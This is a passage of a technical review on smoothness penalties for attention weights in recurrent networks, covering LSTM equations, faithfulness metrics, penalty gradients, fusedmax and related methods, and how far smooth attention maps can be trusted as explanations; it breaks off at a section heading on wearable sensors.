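# Smoothness penalties on attention weights and the trustworthiness of attention explanations in recurrent models

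## Attention in recurrent networks and what a trustworthy explanation is

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a motion sensor, one position at a time, and carries a memory forward from each step to the next. Many recurrent networks also have an attention mechanism, which gives every position a weight and bases the output on a weighted sum. People often draw these weights as a heat map over the input and take the darkest positions to be the reason for the output. A smoothness penalty is a term in the training loss that discourages large differences between the weights of neighbouring positions. It is meant to produce a heat map with continuous regions instead of scattered spikes. Whether such a map also describes more accurately how the network reached its output depends on what the weights multiply.

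### How an LSTM reads a sequence

Most of the relevant research uses the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. At position $t$ the LSTM takes in the current input $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, a vector, and computes

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
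$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The model learns the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ therefore sets how much of the old memory $c_{t-1}$ to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state.

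Substituting the memory equation into itself, from an empty memory at the start, gives

$$c_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \Big( \prod_{r=s+1}^{t} f_r \Big) \odot i_s \odot \tilde{c}_s$$

Every earlier position $s$ thus leaves a trace in the memory at $t$, scaled down by all the forget gates in between. After ten steps, about 35% of the trace remains if each forget gate is 0.9, and about 90% if each is 0.99. Earlier positions also affect the memory through the previous hidden state, which enters all three gates and the candidate, so the effect of a new reading depends on what came before it.

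A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) adds a second network that reads the sequence from end to start, and joins the two hidden states at each position. Each joined state then holds information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the input near its position, as Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) pointed out for the recurrent network in their translation system in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. However, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, suspect that LSTM hidden states often summarise the entire context and are not specific to their own words.

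### From hidden states to attention weights

A plain LSTM classifier predicts from the last hidden state alone. Attention lets it draw on all of them, and Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it so that a translation system would not have to compress a long sentence into one vector of fixed length. The computation has four steps. First comes a score for each hidden state:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q + b)$$

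Here $q$ is a query, for example the hidden state that represents a question about the text; a classifier with a single input can do without it. Other scoring functions exist, and the choice matters little for what follows. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(e_s)}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one over the $T$ positions. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One position can gain weight only if others lose it. The third step forms the context vector, and the fourth predicts from it:

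$$z = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_y z)$$

The training data contain correct outputs but no correct attention weights, so the network learns whatever weights help it predict. The weights also multiply hidden states rather than inputs. A large $\alpha_t$ means that the vector $h_t$ makes up a large share of the sum, but much of the content of $h_t$ may come from other positions.

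### Reading the weights as an explanation

Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2018) give an example from body-worn sensors in *Understanding and Improving Recurrent Networks for Human Activity Recognition by Continuous Attention*. A 5.12-second window is labelled "walking", but the person walks only at the beginning and is then still. An LSTM with ordinary attention put its weight on timestep 43, where the walking ends, and on the last timestep. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the hidden state at timestep 43 encodes the walking that preceded it, and that the last hidden state retains some of that information. This is a better explanation than the naive reading that the model recognised walking from two instants, since the person was still at one of them. A second model, trained with a smoothness penalty, spread its weight over timesteps 0 to 43, with the weight fading by about timestep 70. Its map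 looks much more like what a person would mark, but the two models were trained separately, and each map could accurately describe its own model, or neither could. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an LSTM accumulates information through time, which makes the contribution of each timestep hard to determine.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives the example of a hostile film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". A BiLSTM scored the review 0.01, close to the negative end, with heavy attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace chose the example to dispute the obvious conclusion that "waste" produced the score. The debate that followed has mostly concerned simple BiLSTM classifiers. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, these have only a single attention mechanism, unlike transformers.

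The two examples also show why smooth weights might be desirable for one kind of data and not the other. Zeng and colleagues argue that a sharp spike is reasonable for "This is a good restaurant" because the word "good" carries the sentiment. An activity such as walking occupies a run of consecutive readings, so they expect the selected positions to form a run as well. Their argument concerns where the evidence lies in the signal and does not establish where the network stores that evidence in its hidden states.

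### What makes an explanation trustworthy

Four properties of an explanation are easy to confuse, and the literature does not use the terms consistently.

- **Faithfulness** is how far an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. For attention, Mohankumar and colleagues require that a higher weight imply a greater impact on the prediction.
- **Plausibility** is how far an explanation agrees with what people regard as good evidence.
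- **Readability** is how easily and accurately a person can take the explanation in, whether or not it is faithful.
- **Stability** is how little the explanation changes when someone alters the input slightly or retrains the model.

An explanation warrants trust as an account of the model only if it is faithful. Making an unfaithful explanation more readable only helps people reach a mistaken belief faster. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They argue that if the judge takes the explanation for the model's reasoning, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst possible outcome.

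Asking people which heat map looks better therefore cannot test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people perform better with the explanation than without it does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to rely on the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for assessing how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, rather than calling it simply faithful or unfaithful, since any explanation simpler than the model loses some information.

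A faithful explanation that seems implausible may have exposed a fault in the model, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of how researchers formalise the properties of explanations. A penalty that makes attention look sensible could hide such a fault if it changes the weights without changing what the model relies on.

### Three kinds of smoothness

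Researchers use "smooth" and "stable" for at least three different things. The smoothness penalty concerns smoothness across positions, meaning that adjacent positions within one input have similar weights.

Smoothness across similar inputs is a form of stability, meaning that inputs that differ slightly get similar explanations. In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) changed "This film is just plain horrible" to "This movie is just plain terrible". A model with ordinary attention rated the first sentence negative with 99.9% confidence and the second positive with 59.2% confidence, and its heat map changed as well. Smoothness across training runs means that the same architecture gives similar explanations when trained from different random starting points. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained convolutional and BiLSTM classifiers with ten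 random seeds each. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important units in the explanations differed from one seed to another.

None of the three implies the others. Attention can vary smoothly across the positions of each input and still shift to other positions when a word is replaced by a synonym or the model is retrained, while a jagged pattern can stay almost the same through both changes. Results about one kind of smoothness therefore do not carry over to the others. Explanation smoothing, for example, usually means averaging the explanations of many similar inputs, not smoothing across neighbouring positions. Subhash and colleagues cite one study in which this averaging reduced faithfulness and another that proved it increases faithfulness under certain assumptions.

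Smoothness across positions also differs from simplicity. An explanation's complexity is often measured by the entropy of its weights, which is low when a few positions hold most of the weight. Entropy ignores order, so the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 have the same entropy as 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, though the first set is smoother. Weights are smoothest when they are all equal, but equal weights have the highest possible entropy and single out no position.

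### How researchers measure faithfulness

An erasure test removes the positions that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the output changes, compared with removing others. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, use two versions. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the selected positions. Then

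$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the selected positions and $p(r)$ uses the selected positions alone. Suppose a model is 90% confident. If its confidence falls to 40% without the selected words, comprehensiveness is 0.50, and high is good. If it stays at 85% with only those words, sufficiency is 0.05, and low is good. For continuous weights, DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

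Both scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. Training with a smoothness penalty produces a different model, so a difference in raw scores may have nothing to do with the quality of the attention. Each model needs its own baseline from randomly chosen positions. For sensor data, single random positions are probably too weak a baseline, because neighbouring readings carry nearly the same information. Deleting one reading leaves a near copy beside it, while deleting a whole run removes the information. Since smooth weights select runs, a fair comparison would delete random runs of the same length. The scores can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a procedure that raised the comprehensiveness of attention on one dataset from 0.13 to 0.61 with no change in the model's accuracy score. The same procedure raised the comprehensiveness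 of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65.

Another approach compares the ranking by attention weight with the ranking by an attribution method, which computes an importance score for each input position. Three such methods recur:

- The gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input value changes, and its absolute size serves as the importance score, $|\partial f / \partial x_t|$.
- Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline input, often all zeros, to the actual input, and multiply the result by the difference between the two.
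- SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value from game theory, averages the change in output from adding a position over all possible sets of the other positions.

Kendall's rank correlation is then $\tau = (C - D)/(C + D)$, where $C$ is the number of pairs of positions that the two rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite order. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Five positions form ten pairs, so eight agreements and two disagreements give 0.6. For the "waste" review, Jain and Wallace found a correlation of 0.29 between attention and gradients. Low agreement is a warning, but it does not show whether the attention or the attribution is wrong, because attributions also only approximate the model. In long inputs, most pairs involve positions with almost no weight, whose order may be close to arbitrary.

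The last approach compares the weights with positions known to be important. If people marked those positions as evidence, agreement with their marks measures plausibility, which can diverge from faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues trained an LSTM with attention on reports of clinical trials. On a scale where 1 means that all marked words rank above all others, attention scored 0.506 and random ranking 0.014. Yet the comprehensiveness of attention was −0.002, no better than the −0.001 of random ranking. The model was a weak classifier, so erasing words could not lower its confidence much, but attention can still rank the marked words highly without any sign that the output depends on them. If a researcher instead constructs the data so that only certain positions determine the answer, an accurate model must have used information from those positions. Even then, the attention weight may fall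 on a later hidden state that carries the information forward.

### The question in testable parts

Whether a smoothness penalty makes attention more trustworthy depends on four questions, which need different evidence. The first two are whether the penalty makes the weights smoother and whether the model stays as accurate. Both are simple to check by training with and without the penalty. The third is whether attention becomes more faithful. A single pair of models is not enough to show this, given how much attention varied between random seeds in the experiments of Madhyastha and Jain. A convincing comparison needs several training runs with the penalty and several without, with erasure baselines for each model. The fourth is whether attention becomes more readable, which requires measuring how quickly and correctly people take information from the heat maps.

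## What the smoothness penalty does to attention weights

A smoothness penalty depends only on the attention weights, not on the hidden states or the correct output. Its effect on the shape of the weights therefore follows almost entirely from its formula, and simple arithmetic shows which shapes it favours.

### The two penalties and the training loss

For a sequence of $T$ positions, total variation adds up the absolute differences between adjacent weights, and the squared-difference penalty adds up their squares:

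$$\Omega_{\mathrm{TV}}(\alpha) = \sum_{t=2}^{T} |\alpha_t - \alpha_{t-1}| \qquad\qquad \Omega_{\mathrm{SQ}}(\alpha) = \sum_{t=2}^{T} (\alpha_t - \alpha_{t-1})^2$$

Zeng and colleagues use total variation for what they call continuous attention. Saadallah, Tjus and colleagues (2026), in *PhysAttNet*, use the mean of the squared differences in a convolutional forecasting network. In either case, training minimises the prediction error plus the penalty, averaged over $N$ examples:

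$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ \ell\big(y^{(n)}, \hat{y}^{(n)}\big) + \lambda\, \Omega\big(\alpha^{(n)}\big) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the learned parameters and $\ell$ for the prediction error, such as cross-entropy. The penalty strength $\lambda$ determines how large an increase in prediction error a given drop in total variation can offset. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the attention weights change from a single spike, which has a total variation of 2, to an even run over five positions, which has a total variation of 0.4. The penalty falls by 0.16, so under cross-entropy the total loss is lower even if the probability of the correct class falls from 0.90 to 0.77.

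The same $\lambda$ can have different effects in different papers, because the penalty formulas scale differently with sequence length. If attention is spread evenly over half of the sequence, away from both ends, then lengthening the sequence from 10 to 100 positions reduces total variation from 0.4 to 0.04, the sum of squared differences between adjacent weights from 0.08 to 0.0008, and the mean of those squares by a factor of about 1,100. A fixed $\lambda$ may therefore have a strong effect on short windows and almost none on long ones. *Fatigue Assessment using ECG and Actigraphy Sensors* (2020) describes an LSTM whose penalty is total variation multiplied by $T$, which equals 4 at both lengths in this example. The paper's stated reason for the penalty's form is to penalise sequences with little missing data more heavily, rather than to correct for length.

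### How the penalty moves the weights

Let $g_t = \partial\Omega/\partial\alpha_t$ be the direct effect of one weight on the penalty. For a position with a neighbour on each side, total variation gives

$$g_t = \mathrm{sign}(\alpha_t - \alpha_{t-1}) - \mathrm{sign}(\alpha_{t+1} - \alpha_t)$$

At a local peak $g_t$ is 2, at a local trough it is −2, and on a steady rise or fall it is 0. Gradient descent therefore pushes peaks down and troughs up, and exerts no direct push on weights along a steady rise or fall. A small bump receives the same direct push as a tall spike. The first and last positions have only one neighbour each, so $g_t$ there is 1 or −1. Where two adjacent weights are equal, the absolute value has no derivative, and software usually sets it to 0.

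Squared differences give

$$g_t = 4\Big(\alpha_t - \frac{\alpha_{t-1} + \alpha_{t+1}}{2}\Big)$$

for an interior position. The push is now proportional to the gap between a weight and the average of its neighbours. It is zero on a straight slope, as before, but not on a curved one, and it fades as the gap closes.

The network cannot change its weights one at a time, however, because it learns the scores $e_t$ and the softmax ties the weights together. The derivative of the softmax is $\partial\alpha_s/\partial e_t = \alpha_s(\mathbb{1}[s=t] - \alpha_t)$, where the bracketed indicator is 1 if $s = t$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives

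$$\frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial e_t} = \sum_{s} g_s \frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t\Big(g_t - \sum_{s} \alpha_s g_s\Big)$$

What matters for a score is therefore how far the direct effect at its position exceeds the weighted average over the sequence. For total variation this average has a simple value. Grouping the terms of $\sum_s \alpha_s g_s$ by pairs of neighbours leaves each difference multiplied by its own sign, which is the penalty itself. Hence

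$$\frac{\partial \Omega_{\mathrm{TV}}}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t\,(g_t - \Omega_{\mathrm{TV}})$$

For the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, the total variation is 0.6. The direct effects are −1, 0, 2, 0, −1, and the gradients for the scores are −0.16, −0.12, 0.56, −0.12, −0.16, so training lowers the middle score and raises the other four. The second and fourth weights have no direct effect because each lies between a lower and a higher neighbor, but their scores still rise because raising them takes weight from the peak.

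The factor $\alpha_t$ also means that an almost complete spike incurs the largest penalty but receives very little gradient. Suppose one interior position out of ten has weight $a$ and the other nine share the rest equally. The gradient for its score is then $20a(1-a)/9$, which is 0.56 when $a$ is 0.5 but only 0.02 when $a$ is 0.99. A penalty applied from the beginning of training can therefore keep such spikes from forming, but the same penalty introduced late may not easily remove them.

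Adding the gradient of the prediction error gives the whole force on a score:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial e_t}\big(\ell + \lambda\,\Omega_{\mathrm{TV}}\big) = \alpha_t\Big[(h_t - z)^\top \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} + \lambda\,(g_t - \Omega_{\mathrm{TV}})\Big]$$

Only the first term in the brackets contains the hidden state $h_t$ and the context vector $z$, so only that term reflects what a position contributes to the output. If two neighbouring hidden states are nearly the same, their first terms are nearly the same too, and the penalty can shift weight from one to the other with almost no loss of accuracy. The gradient also flows back through the scoring function into the LSTM, so the network can reduce the penalty by making neighbouring hidden states more alike, without learning anything new about which positions matter.

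### Ten positions, six shapes

The table below gives both penalty values for six ways of distributing attention over ten positions. "Interior" means the shape touches neither end, and weights not listed are zero. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but it can come as close as needed.

| Attention weights | Total variation | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| One interior spike of 1 | 2 | 2 |
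| Two separated interior spikes of 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Interior plateau: five weights of 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Interior ramp: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, each divided by 9 | 0.67 | 0.074 |
| Plateau of five touching one end | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Uniform: ten weights of 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The plateau has a lower penalty than the ramp under total variation but a higher one under squared differences. For any interior shape with a single peak, total variation is twice the height of the peak, because the weights rise to it from zero and fall back again, whatever the size of the individual steps. Over five positions, the plateau has the lowest peak and therefore the lowest total variation. Under squared differences, one step of 0.2 adds as much to the penalty as four steps of 0.1, so many small steps are penalised less than a few large ones. The shape with the lowest squared-difference penalty over five interior positions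 is a rounded hump in the proportions 5, 8, 9, 8, 5, with a penalty of 0.057.

The same contrast appears when fitting curves to noisy data. *Adaptive piecewise polynomial estimation via trend filtering* (2013) describes how a total-variation penalty produces a fit made of constant pieces, and compares such methods with smoothing splines, which penalise squared derivatives. In a heat map, penalising total variation tends to produce blocks with clear edges, while penalising squared differences produces a gradual fade. The choice of penalty alone can produce this fade, which a reader could easily mistake for a gradual decline in importance with distance.

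Splitting one spike into two leaves total variation at 2 but halves the squared penalty. Four separated interior spikes of 0.25 would lower the squared penalty to 0.5, with total variation still at 2. Penalizing squared differences can therefore reward a model for scattering its attention, as long as each spike becomes lower.

Both penalties can also reward a model for highlighting positions that contain no evidence. Suppose the evidence is at positions 3, 4, 6 and 7, each with a weight of 0.25. The total variation penalty is 1 and the squared penalty is 0.25. Spreading the weight evenly over positions 3 to 7, including the irrelevant position 5, lowers the penalties to 0.4 and 0.08. The heat map then shows one continuous region, although the evidence is in two separate places.

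Both penalties are lower for a plateau that touches an end of the sequence, because it has only one edge, regardless of where the evidence lies. This matters for LSTMs in particular, because the last hidden state of a forward LSTM is computed from the whole input and is already a likely place for attention. Adding an imaginary weight of zero beyond each end before computing the differences would remove this advantage.

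Both penalties are zero when the attention weights are uniform. The context vector is then the plain average of the hidden states, which may still carry enough information for a good prediction. A large $\lambda$ can thus produce perfectly smooth attention and good accuracy while the explanation doesn't single out any position.

### Why an L1 term does not restore selectivity

An obvious remedy is to add a second penalty that favours concentrated attention. Saadallah and colleagues add an L1 term, the mean of the absolute weights, which they intend to focus attention on compact intervals. L1 penalties do produce many exact zeros in ordinary regression. Softmax weights, however, are positive and sum to one, so

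$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\alpha_t| = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t = \frac{1}{T}$$

whatever the weights are. The gradient formula gives the same answer: $g_t$ is $1/T$ at every position, its weighted average is also $1/T$, and the difference is zero. The term adds a constant to the loss and has no effect on training, however large its coefficient. Any selectivity in PhysAttNet must come from the prediction error or from another term in its loss, which pulls the weights towards bell-shaped profiles around peaks in the signal.

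This fact has been known in statistics for some time. Li, Rangapuram and Slawski (2016), in *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints*, start from it and prove the more general result that no convex penalty can promote sparsity among non-negative weights with a fixed sum. A function is convex if its value at an average of several points is never more than the average of its values at those points. Uniform weights are the average of the $T$ possible single spikes, so a convex penalty is never larger for uniform weights than its average over the spikes. A penalty that promotes sparsity would have to be smaller for every single spike than for uniform weights, so it cannot be convex.

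Total variation and squared differences are both convex, so the result applies to them too. Over ten positions, the single spikes have an average total variation of 1.8, while uniform weights have zero. No value of $\lambda$ can make either penalty favour selective attention by itself.

Li and colleagues instead propose subtracting a multiple of the sum of squared weights, $\sum_t \alpha_t^2$, which is largest for a single spike. *Simplex-Constrained Sparse Bagging* (2026) uses the same technique to choose a few models from an ensemble. The reciprocal of the sum gives an effective number of positions, which is 1 for a spike, 5 for a plateau of five, 4.3 for the ramp and 10 for uniform weights.

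### Entropy and temperature

In attention research, entropy is a common way to control concentration. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, trained BiLSTM classifiers with the added cost

$$\lambda H(\alpha) = -\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \log_T \alpha_t$$

The base-$T$ logarithm makes $H$ run from 0 for a single spike to 1 for uniform weights. Entropy is concave, so the argument about convex penalties does not apply to it, and penalising it does favour spikes. On three text datasets, moderate values of $\lambda$ brought attention closer to the words that people had marked as evidence. Too large a penalty made the attention collapse. When the model had to decide whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, the F-score, a measure of classification accuracy, dropped from 0.815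 to about 0.793 at $\lambda = 0.06$. In one example, the attention had shrunk to the word "with" in the first sentence and "rug" in the second.

An earlier experiment had mixed results. In *Attention-Based Memory Selection Recurrent Network for Language Modeling*, Liu, Chuang and Lee (2016) added an entropy penalty to an LSTM that predicts the next word. Perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, fell from 133.4 to 131.4 on a corpus of written English, but rose from 92.5 to 99.8 on telephone conversations and from 86.9 to 88.3 on Chinese news. They concluded that the assumption of sparse attention is probably not very accurate.

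Entropy ignores the order of the weights, so an entropy penalty cannot replace a smoothness penalty. When the two are combined, the smoothness penalty favours spreading the weights and the entropy penalty favours concentrating them, so their relative strength sets the width of the attended region. For example, if the penalty is total variation plus twice the normalised entropy, then over ten positions an interior spike and uniform weights both have a penalty of 2. Two adjacent interior weights of 0.5 have a penalty of 1.60, the lowest of any interior plateau. However, a spike on the first or last position has a penalty of only 1, so total variation's lower penalty at the ends becomes a bigger problem when a second term favours concentration.

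Temperature is a number $\tau$ that divides the scores before the softmax, so that $\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(e/\tau)$. At the usual temperature of 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature flattens the weights but never changes their order, so every local peak remains a local peak. For example, the weights 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 have a total variation of 0.80. Doubling the temperature turns them into 0.21, 0.15, 0.29, 0.15, 0.21 and reduces the total variation to 0.41, although the weights still rise and fall at the same positions.

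A network can flatten its attention weights without a temperature setting by shrinking all of its scores, which has exactly the same effect as raising the temperature. This can satisfy a smoothness penalty without bringing related positions together. A drop in total variation is therefore weak evidence that attention has become better organised, unless the entropy or the effective number of positions has stayed about the same. *SPEAR* (Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues, 2026) combines total variation with a learned temperature and a penalty that keeps the temperature near a reference value, but the network can still rescale the scores.

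### Smoothing inside the attention function

A training penalty leaves the softmax as it is. Once training ends, the penalty is gone, and an unusual input can still produce a spike. The alternative is to replace the softmax with a function that smooths the weights every time the model runs. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, developed such a function, fusedmax, by treating attention as a small optimisation problem. Given a vector of scores $e$, the attention weights are the solution of

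$$\alpha = \arg\max_{y \in \Delta}\; y^\top e - \gamma\,R(y)$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of non-negative weights that sum to one, $R$ is a regulariser and $\gamma$ its strength. The first term alone would put all the weight on the highest score, and the choice of $R$ determines how the weight spreads.

- If $R$ is the negative entropy, $\sum_t y_t \log y_t$, the solution is the softmax with temperature $\gamma$. Temperature is thus the strength of a reward for high entropy. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same correspondence.
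- If $R$ is half the sum of squared weights, the solution is sparsemax, an earlier alternative to the softmax that gives low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero.
- If $R$ is half the sum of squared weights plus $\lambda$ times total variation, the solution is fusedmax.

For fusedmax the problem is equivalent to

$$\alpha = \arg\min_{y \in \Delta}\; \frac{1}{2}\,\lVert y - e/\gamma \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=2}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-1}|$$

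Niculae and Blondel prove that two steps compute the attention weights exactly. The first ignores the constraint that the weights sum to one and smooths the scores under the total-variation cost. Adjacent scores that are close together merge into a group and take the group's average, lowered by $2\lambda$ divided by the group's size if the group is a local peak, or raised by the same amount if it is a local trough. The second step subtracts a constant from every value and sets negative results to zero, with the constant chosen so that the weights sum to one.

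With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the setting in all the published experiments, fusedmax turns the scores 0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.1 into weights of 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0. It first merges the three middle scores at 0.8 − 0.2/3 = 0.733 and raises the outer ones to 0.3 and 0.2, then subtracts 0.4 from each and sets the negatives to zero. For the same scores, sparsemax gives 0, 0.43, 0.23, 0.33, 0 and softmax gives 0.14, 0.27, 0.22, 0.25, 0.12. Only fusedmax produces a plateau of exactly equal weights. A total-variation penalty on softmax weights can approximate a plateau, but softmax weights are exactly equal only when their scores are.

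The exact zeros are somewhat useful for explanation, because a hidden state with zero weight contributes nothing to the context vector. However, the input at that position may still affect the output through later hidden states. The ties make the map less informative, since it no longer ranks the positions within a group. Backpropagation also gives every score in a group the same gradient, because a small change to any one of them moves the group's common value by the same amount.

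Another difference is that a training penalty raises the loss of a model with spiky attention throughout training, whereas fusedmax adds nothing to the loss. The strength of fusedmax's smoothing depends on the size of $\lambda$ relative to the scores. Multiplying the five scores above by ten makes fusedmax put all the weight on the second position. A network that predicts better with a spike can therefore learn scores that are far enough apart to produce one. Fusedmax guarantees the best compromise between the scores and smoothness at a given $\lambda$, but it does not guarantee smooth attention.

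### Fusedmax on language tasks

Niculae and Blondel replaced the softmax in existing recurrent models for textual entailment, translation and the summarisation of news sentences, and left the rest of each model unchanged. In textual entailment, the model classifies a sentence as supporting a hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither. BLEU measures the overlap between a model's translations and translations written by people, and ROUGE does the same for summaries.

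| Task and measure | Softmax | Sparsemax | Fusedmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, accuracy (%) | 81.66 | 82.39 | 82.41 |
| Summarisation, DUC 2003, ROUGE-1 | 26.63 | 26.54 | 27.12 |
| Summarisation, DUC 2004, ROUGE-1 | 27.16 | 27.69 | 28.42 |
| Summarisation, Gigaword, ROUGE-1 | 35.13 | 36.04 | 36.09 |
| Translation, English to Swedish, BLEU | 34.97 | 35.09 | 34.30 |
| Translation, Romanian to English, BLEU | 17.86 | 17.46 | 18.29 |

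The comparison between fusedmax and sparsemax matters most, because it separates the effect of the total variation penalty from that of sparsity. On entailment the two differ by 0.02 percentage points, or about two of the 9,824 test pairs, so nearly all of the gain over softmax comes from sparsity. Smoothing helps most clearly on the two DUC summarisation sets, where a single summary word often corresponds to a whole phrase of the source and a preference for contiguous runs makes sense. In translation, every attention function came within one BLEU point of the best, and fusedmax scored slightly below softmax on nearly every test set for translation out of English. Each figure is a single score with no spread over random seeds, so the small differences are hard to interpret.

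Smoothing inside the network thus reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks. The evidence that it improved explanations is much weaker and consists of example heat maps. One of them concerns the hypothesis "No one is dancing" and a text in which a band is playing on stage and the attendants are dancing to the music. All the models correctly predicted a contradiction, and Niculae and Blondel point out that fusedmax identified the meaningful segment "band is playing". That segment is contiguous, grammatical and easy to read, but it does not establish the contradiction, which lies in the statement that people are dancing.

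The same framework extends to other arrangements of positions. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (2020) introduces TVmax, which adds up differences along the rows and columns of an image and so favours connected patches. Niculae and Blondel's second function, oscarmax, encourages equal weights within groups that need not be contiguous.

### Neighbours that raise each other's scores

Total variation and fusedmax treat every pair of neighbours alike, even when an abrupt change in the input separates them. Goyal, Sahu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Temporal Coherence for Multi-modal Video Categorization*, take account of how similar the neighbours are. Their formula for recurrent networks adds to each score the scores of nearby positions, scaled by the similarity of the hidden states:

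$$\tilde{e}_t = e_t + \sum_{j \in N_t} d_{tj}\, e_j, \qquad d_{tj} = \exp\big(-\lVert h_t - h_j \rVert\big), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{e})$$

The set $N_t$ contains the positions within a fixed distance of $t$. The factor $d_{tj}$ is 1 for identical hidden states and approaches 0 as they move apart, so scores hardly spread across a change of scene that also changes the hidden states. If two positions are each other's only neighbours, with scores of 2 and 1 and a similarity of 0.8, their new scores are 2.8 and 2.6. The first position's weight falls from 2.7 times the second's to 1.2 times. The gap between the scores of two such neighbours is multiplied by $1 - d_{tj}$. Their weights therefore become equal only if their hidden states are identical or their scores were already equal, although Goyal and colleagues state that such neighbours end up with equal weights.

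Under the coherence formula, similar neighbours raise each other's scores only if those scores are positive. Suppose two similar neighbours and a third, isolated position all have a score of 1. With a similarity of 0.8, the pair rises to 1.8 each and the isolated position stays at 1, which gives weights of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. Subtracting 2 from all three original scores would not change the weights in an ordinary softmax. With the coherence formula, however, the pair falls to −1.8 each while the isolated position stays at −1, and the weights become 0.24, 0.24 and 0.53. So whether the formula favours or avoids long, uniform stretches depends on the overall level of the scores.

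The formula adds the neighbours' scores rather than averaging them, so it can sharpen attention while smoothing it. If five consecutive positions have identical hidden states and a score of 1 each, the middle one reaches a score of 5 when its neighbourhood covers all of them. An isolated position with the same original score stays at 1 and receives about one fifty-fifth of the middle position's weight. When scores are positive, positions near the ends are at a disadvantage because they have fewer neighbours, whereas the two penalties favour these positions by penalising them less.

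Goyal and colleagues built the model with a convolutional layer. This layer only approximates the formula, because an ordinary convolution applies the same filter to every input, whereas the similarity factors vary with the hidden states. On a large collection of YouTube videos, the change raised the global average precision (a summary of precision and recall over all predictions) of a recurrent network with attention from 89.9% to 90.7%.

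## Recurrent and other sequence models trained with and without the penalty

Researchers usually add a smoothness penalty to a recurrent network to improve its predictions. They train one model with the penalty and one without, compare the errors, and sometimes plot the attention weights for an example or two. Such comparisons are a reasonable test of whether the penalty hurts accuracy, but they provide much less evidence about the weights.

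### Continuous attention on wearable sensors

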